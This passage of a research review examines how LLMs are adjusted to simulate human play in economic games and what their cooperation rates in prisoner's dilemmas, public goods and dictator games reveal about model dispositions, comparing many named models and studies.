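A score of 0 therefore means the fit is no better than the uninformed simulation's, and 100 means it is as close as a second group of people's would typically be.

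| Game family | No profile | Best general persona | One feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In every family of games, a profile with a single feature did best. For public goods games, that feature was withdrawal after bad behaviour by others. This makes sense because most LLMs keep contributing when people would cut back, and the profile describes a participant who cuts back. The simulation got worse when the profile described how readily a participant makes promises.

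The gains depended on which kind of game the profiles came from. When Na and colleagues used the best one-feature profile from the money-request games to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far below the score with no profile. The selected features also changed when they used different LLMs. Na and colleagues caution that a useful feature is not necessarily a stable psychological trait, since its usefulness depends on how the simulating model interprets it.

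### Training on human choices

Researchers can also change the model's weights. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this to create Centaur, which they described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They converted 160 psychological experiments with about 60,000 participants into text and called the collection Psych-101. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and chose. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones.

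The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. For new participants in familiar experiments, specialised cognitive models scored 0.56 and Centaur about 0.43, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 65%. The next table shows results for experiments that differed from those in the training data.

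| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Psych-101 focuses on learning and individual decisions, and the researchers said they still intended to add economic games. They did test Centaur on such games, using data from the experiment in which Akata and colleagues had people play against GPT-4. Centaur also predicted these people's choices well, although it had not trained on them.

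Predicting a person's next choice in a repeated game is easier than it sounds, because the model is given everything the person has done so far. In the 161 laboratory sessions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, predicting the average cooperation rate every time would score 0.69. A table of only five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round, would improve the score to 0.39. Because the table contains no payoffs, it could not predict how cooperation changes between games. A harder test is to have the model generate a whole session from its own choices. Centaur passed this test in two learning tasks and in one where participants predicted other players' moves, but it was not tested in a cooperation game against copies of itself.

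Critics have objected mainly to the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can produce human-like outputs without any human-like process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because it specifies no mechanisms. The paper also predicts that the same training would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's responses with 35%. That result doesn't answer the objection about training, because nobody had trained Centaur on the agent's responses.

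These criticisms are serious for anyone who wants to explain how people learn to cooperate, but they matter less to a researcher who only wants to replace participants.

Training can also make models less like people. Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The further training generally made models worse at predicting human choices, by 0.11 standard deviations on average for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved. Most studies of LLMs in games use the further-trained versions, so part of the gap between LLMs and people may come from this further training.

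Centaur is evidence that further training can also help. Training on human choices improved its predictions of people on new tasks in Psych-201 by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This average covers many kinds of task, so it does not show that predictions improved in games of cooperation. Psych-201 has more social experiments than its predecessor, including a large study of public goods games, but Binz and colleagues used it to test existing models, not to train a new one.

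### Predicting a new treatment

An adjusted agent is most useful if it can predict what people will do under conditions that no experiment has tried. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's six-parameter learning model predicted cooperation in kinds of game it had not been fitted to. This is close to such a test, except that researchers had already collected the results for those games.

Manning and Horton went further by collecting new human data after building their agents. They gave GPT-4o instructions describing different degrees of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the original 11–20 game. They then tested it on other versions of the game. Mixtures of historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version but failed on others, much like the instruction to offer between $6 and $9.

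Manning and Horton first tested the mixture on new human data from four games with smaller ranges of numbers. Its prediction error was 53–73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. For a larger test, they defined 883,320 games by varying the range, the bonus and other rules, drew 1,500 at random, and paid 4,500 people to play one each. On average, the mixture assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did. The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against an established model of limited strategic reasoning. Because they drew the games at random, the result applies to the whole set of 883,320, but not to games outside it.

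This is the strongest test that any of the adjustment methods has faced. However, the games all derive from one that mainly measures how people guess what others will do. Some of the 1,500 games were cooperative, but the experiment did not include repeated play, punishment or offers that a partner could refuse.

| Method | Test furthest from the data used for adjustment | Human data for that test |
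|---|---|---|
| Mixture of types (Manning and Horton) | 1,500 new games | Collected after building the agents |
| Step-by-step answers with a verifier (Cera Palatsi and colleagues) | 320 new games | None collected |
| Behavioural profiles (Na and colleagues) | New rules within each family of games | Existing data from other participants |
| Training on human choices (Centaur) | New kinds of task | Existing data from other participants |

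Even a method that matches people under new rules may fail to predict the effect of changing the rules. Na and colleagues found this in the money-request games. Their best profile improved the match with human choices when they pooled all games with the same type of bonus. But when they compared each game separately, the LLM did better without a profile. The profile had helped to reproduce how often people request each amount overall, but not how their requests differ between games. In the public goods games, they took profiles only from earlier games with the same options for communication, reward and punishment, so they didn't test whether profiles from groups without punishment would predict what happens when an experimenter introduces it.

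Cera Palatsi and colleagues have prepared a test of this kind for one-shot games. They extended S and T to cover every whole number from 0 to 20, recorded Llama's choices in the 320 additional games, and preregistered the design of a human experiment. In one of these games, S is 4 and T is 2, so defecting is better only against a defector, and then by one point. In the Nash solution they computed for this game, everyone cooperates, while the rules of the five Barcelona types imply 73% cooperation. Llama's choices in that part of the grid look random.

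## What a gap says about an agent's disposition

Fitting a model to human data makes it a better stand-in for people, but it also removes the differences that matter to someone who wants to know how the model itself tends to behave. Suppose an unadjusted model cooperates in 70% of decisions where people cooperate in 37%. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a cooperative disposition, a stable tendency to cooperate across situations, wordings and games. That conclusion depends on four premises:

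1. The model understood the rules and payoffs.
2. Its choices reflect a preference about outcomes, for itself or for others.
3. The same preference holds in other games.
4. It also holds outside games.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the general question of what we can infer from an LLM's behaviour in an economic game back to John Horton's early simulations.

### Did the model understand the game?

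A model may cooperate because it has misread the payoffs, or because the prompt resembles stories in which cooperating is the right answer. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by pairing the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. A player who understands the harmony game and wants points has no reason to defect. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not cooperate reliably in it, but the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time.

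A model that always cooperates would pass this test without understanding anything. The newer models' success is more convincing because their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied, mainly with the partner's strategy and reputation. Over 20 rounds, they faced scripted partners that were either generous or exploitative.

Researchers can also ask about the payoffs directly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have not contributed. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. If all six players contribute 2 units per round, they reach the target and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is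 0.9. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

In separate calls, the researchers asked five models which of these two courses paid more. The right answer depends on the risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually gave it. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 mostly answered that keeping the money paid more, so even the first premise is doubtful for them.

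A model can answer correctly without using its answers. The three models that answered well still contributed about 20 units whether the risk was low or high. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older case in which GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between two options but did not act on the prediction.

### Contributions that help nobody

When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so a contribution costs the giver money and benefits no one. Neither self-interest, concern for others, nor fear of risk can explain it. The table gives average contributions out of 40 in groups made up of copies of one model.

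| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

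Four of the five models contributed with the original prompt. Huynh and colleagues call this a default, meaning behaviour that barely changes with the risk. Such a default is a serious problem for the second premise, because at higher risks the same contributions would look like public spirit.

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but not what the player should aim for, so a model could reasonably take reaching the target as its task. Removing the loaded wording changed little, but adding that only the player's own cash payoff mattered cut the contributions of Claude and Gemini almost to zero. These two models can evidently act on payoffs when the instructions make payoffs the goal. Their original contributions show which goal they assume when none is given, which may be a stable tendency but is not the same as caring about the other players' earnings. Huynh and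 colleagues did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so part of the change may have come from telling the models to be selfish and not from giving them a clear goal.

The models' choices were not completely fixed either. When the other five players followed scripts, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed. The risk accounted for at most 5%, compared with half if the models had always made the most profitable reply. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna also nearly stopped contributing once they could no longer change the outcome, while Qwen and Grok wasted another 8 to 16 units per game. The second premise is thus partly true of some models, whose choices depend on some things that affect the outcome but not on others.

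Consistent choices are necessary for a preference but not sufficient. A program that always gives away an equal share is perfectly consistent but has no preference about the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* notes that newer GPT models have come closer to satisfying the textbook axioms of rational choice. This is a further argument for the premise, but it doesn't prove it.

### Cooperation across 25 models

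The third premise needs data on the same models in many games. Affonso collected these in April 2026 from 25 models by seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, which included auctions, bargaining, trust games and coordination games as well as cooperation games. The table gives each model's average cooperation rate in the ten cooperation games, which were four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other dilemmas.

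| Developer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8%; 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5%; 2.0 Flash: 8.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-5.4: 48.4%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
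| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4% |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 36.6%; V3: 31.0% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% |

The models differed much less in other kinds of game. Affonso measures this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.06 for success at coordinating and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the cooperation rates in the table. Affonso concludes that training on similar text makes models similarly competent, while each developer's later training gives its models a distinct "strategic personality".

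Knowing a model's developer helps predict the results of Anthropic's four larger models, which are within 2.5 percentage points of each other. It helps little with other models, since OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Affonso also reports opposite trends over successive generations, with cooperation falling at OpenAI and rising at Google. The trends are clear among small models of the same type. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% in OpenAI's Mini models and rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. It is safer to conclude that cooperation can change greatly from one version to the next, in either direction.

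Some of the differences in cooperation between models come from the opponents they faced. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, themselves and scripted strategies, five times in each combination. The other nine, including Anthropic's four larger models, played only scripted strategies, once each. After the first round, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5's only 50% of the time. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after a partner had cooperated and 5.1% after a partner had defected. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, these rates would give it 51% cooperation instead of 37%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 32 points to 17. This correction is probably too large, because partners such as tit for tat defect more against a model that defects. The opponents hardly matter for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated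 about 2% of the time even after a partner had cooperated.

A model's high cooperation rate is some guide to how it will behave in a trust game, but very little guide to how hard it will bargain. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more, with trust scores rising from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, scoring 0.59 for trust though it cooperated only 20% of the time. In bargaining, cooperative models did not ask for less.

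### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso's prompts gave the number of rounds, so the models could know which round was the last. This matters because sustained cooperation is surprising only if players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to correct its first version, which compared cooperation with the prediction for a known last round even though the models never learned when the game would end.

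People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. The table shows Affonso's results for selected models.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
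| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso interprets the first three models' play as cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the experiment can't rule out the rival explanation that these models don't think ahead to the end of the game.

The last two columns narrow down what "for its own sake" could mean. Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection, so at most it values returning cooperation, not cooperating regardless of what its partner does. With 59% of its partners cooperating in round nine, its usual rates would lead it to cooperate in 57% of last rounds, which is what it did. Its play therefore looks like ordinary reciprocity, unaffected by the round number. A player who values reciprocity would behave this way, but so would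 one who never considers that the game is ending.

Inability is unlikely to explain the gap for Claude models in general. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), LLMs wrote strategies in advance, some under instructions to be selfish. The selfish strategies from every model, including Claude, almost always defected in the final round, on the reasoning that there was no later cooperation left to encourage. The models can therefore work out what the last round means when given a selfish goal, but this doesn't show whether they do so unprompted during play.

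The models' written reasoning supports Affonso's interpretation, since Claude models refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But they use such words two to three times as often as other developers' models throughout the games, so the words may be part of the same habit as the choices. Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk are a reason for caution, because they also looked cooperative but disappeared once the prompt stated a selfish goal. Cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma does at least benefit the partner. Researchers could remove that benefit by fixing the partner's last-round payoff in advance. A model that cooperates for the partner's sake should then defect, while one following a habit should still cooperate.

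Affonso interprets the drop to zero among the Gemini models as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The drop could equally come from a learned rule about last rounds, like the one that seems to have made Qwen3-32B defect at the end of a game in which defecting lowered its score.

Affonso's newest models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. De Melo and colleagues found the same contrast among models of about that age: some kept cooperating, while others systematically defected in the last round. Huynh and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but in a game where a last contribution can save everyone's money. When the pool was one round of fair shares short of the target, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite withheld its contribution only 0.1% of the time, compared with 92% for Qwen3-235B. That doesn't show what Gemini would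 do in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a player more.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Li and Shirado compared models with and without extended reasoning from four developers, running each one-shot game 100 times per model.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
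| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, although the drop was small for Claude. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models also punished less, while DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less in one game and more in two others. In a ten-round public goods game played in groups of four, GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and o1 groups earned 740.

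Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". So the extra steps may have given it a selfish goal as well as more thought. Huynh and colleagues found that stating such a goal can change play completely.

The name for this pattern, "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", comes from a disputed finding that people who decide faster cooperate more. Li and Shirado speculate that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, while reasoning methods partly descend from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

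Affonso's results show that reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Extended thinking barely changed how much Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its ordinary one. One possible reason is that most of Affonso's games were repeated. An agent that reasons more about a one-shot dilemma will find that defection gives the higher payoff, but in a repeated one it may find that cooperation does if the partner reciprocates. Neither study varied repetition and reasoning together, so this explanation is a guess.

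Teo proposes a broader explanation of the gaps, in which people's play equals the textbook solution plus a correction, δ, that arises because people can't compute everything. On this account, LLMs retrieve the textbook solution from their training text and so have no δ. The solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so people's 37% cooperation rate is entirely δ, and an LLM should hardly ever cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 fits this prediction, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradict it, as do most of the cooperation studies Teo compiled, in which LLMs cooperated more than people.

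How developers train their models is another likely cause. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models resemble each other because they are trained on feedback guided by written principles. Comparing finished models can't establish this, because different developers' models also differ in many other ways.

### Features inside a model that affect giving

Changing something inside the model and observing its choices is a more direct way to study causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. The model gave away 46% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49% when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker and 22% when the prompt described it as selfish.

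As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few active "features", which are often easier to interpret. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts and were consistent across eight reworded versions. Some features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", while others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

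Next, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set selected features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing those more active in quick judgements, such as recognising sentiment, reduced it by only 1.0 point. Changing a random set of the remaining features had an effect of 0.6 points. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt.

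Finally, the researchers combined the differences into a single direction, f, and added it to the model's internal state h under a neutral prompt:

new h = h + α × f.

A positive α moved the model towards an equal split and a negative α towards giving nothing. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that grows before it reaches a recipient, who may return some, the same f raised the model's average investment from 16% of its money to 43% with α at 1 and lowered it to 3% with α at −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game changed in the same directions. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so f does not simply make the model write larger numbers.

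This is the best evidence for the third premise, because one internal change affected several games at once. What f represents is less clear. With a positive α, the model also demanded more as a responder in the ultimatum game. A generous responder would settle for less, so f seems closer to a preference for equal shares than to generosity. Zhang and colleagues found f by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so although these features can change the model's choices, others may be responsible for the 46% it gives without such instructions. The result also comes from one small model.

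### From games to realistic tasks

The fourth premise has some support in people. Li and Shirado cite research in which individuals behaved consistently across cooperation games, and their choices correlated with how they treated others in real life. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) warns that it is uncertain how well economic games reflect real behaviour, since small changes in design can alter the results. For instance, people give less in the dictator game when they can also take money from the other player.

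There is little evidence of this kind for LLMs. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play six games, then put copies of each model in teams that shared a budget to analyse data and write a scientific report. Another LLM scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour, after controlling for model size and ability test results.

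| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taking more from a pool needed for joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Giving more to one's group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property that predicts how well teams work. Behaviour in the games does seem to provide some information about the teams, but the signs in the table don't support a simple link between cooperation and success. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. Taking from the pool is the only one of these behaviours with a consistent association, and it is an imperfect measure of selfishness. Under the game's rules, joint production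 fails if everyone takes 5 units and succeeds if everyone takes 6, so a player who takes too little also harms the group.

The analysis probably also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats thousands of tests with the same 41 models as separate observations, although the behaviours vary only between models. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as associations, since some other feature of a model could affect both its play and its reports. The study doesn't test whether a model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma would keep an agreement it had made for a user.

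### Agents trained only on reward

With an agent trained only on reward, the inference works differently. Such an agent has a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected discounted return. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) writes this as

V_t = E[r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … ],

where r is the reward in each round and γ is the discount factor. If the agent cooperates, the explanation lies in the reward, the partners it met during training and the value of γ.

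With the usual payoffs, an agent does best against a grim-trigger partner by cooperating if the discount factor γ is above one half and defecting if it is below. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting is best at any γ. The same learning rule can therefore produce a cooperator or a defector without any change in what the agent is rewarded for.

A person who turns down money from a stranger in a one-shot game shows a motive other than money, but when the Q-learning agents in the ultimatum game refused low offers, their behavior showed only that refusing had led to better offers later. A researcher can find out whether such an agent values other players' payoffs by reading its reward function instead of inferring it from play. In the Clean Up experiment, for example, the designers wrote the agents' concern for reputation into the reward as a term.

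A trained policy can still be a disposition, in the sense of a stable tendency, because the agent may keep following it after its partners or payoffs change. This is easiest to overlook in games that resemble real activities, where, as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains, cooperation is a whole policy rather than a single action. An agent that walks to the river in Clean Up may be about to clean it or only passing by, so researchers have to observe it for long enough, and with enough different partners, to learn its policy.

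LLMs fall between the two cases. Their developers also train them on rewards, but mostly for tasks unlike these games, and seldom publish the details. Researchers can't look up what an LLM's training rewarded in a prisoner's dilemma, so they have to rely on its choices.

### Is human play the right standard?

A researcher who wants to simulate people needs agents that play as people do, mistakes included. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5% and GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% are both errors. Teo argues that LLMs are reliable substitutes only where δ is small, meaning that people stay close to the textbook solution. Where δ is larger, he argues, better prompts will not remove the problem.

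Li and Shirado worry that people who rely on reasoning models for advice may lose the unspoken habits of cooperation that societies depend on. They want AI that supports those habits, but they don't ask it to imitate people exactly. They also warn against unconditional generosity, because free riders can exploit it.

The collective-risk game shows why an agent acting for someone may do better by playing differently from people. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. An agent that matched people at 90% would often let its group lose everything, while groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded every time. At 10%, the people were right not to reach the target, and Gemini's groups spent half their money on avoiding a small risk. A user would want an agent that does better than people at 90% and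 is as restrained as they are at 10%. For this reason, Huynh and colleagues judge the models mainly against the best payoff a group could achieve. Cooperating more than people do doesn't count in a model's favor by this measure. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target but contributed so much that they lost 80% of the achievable payoff.

The last round of a prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner then earns its user 5 points instead of 3. But if many people use the same model, others will learn that it always defects at the end, which gives them a reason to defect in the round before. An agent that keeps cooperating avoids this, but a partner who expects it to cooperate can defect in the last round and leave its user with no points for that round. Affonso regards only the kind of cooperation shown by the first three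 Claude models as robust to exploitation at the end of a game. That holds for their partners, who can rely on them to cooperate, but their users can still be exploited.

Users may also judge an agent by what they consider appropriate, which can differ from both what people do and what pays best. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* asks people which choices are acceptable when an LLM plays the dictator and ultimatum games on someone's behalf. It suggests that future studies test whether people object more to an LLM that makes the only decision, as a dictator does, than to one that responds to someone else's offer.
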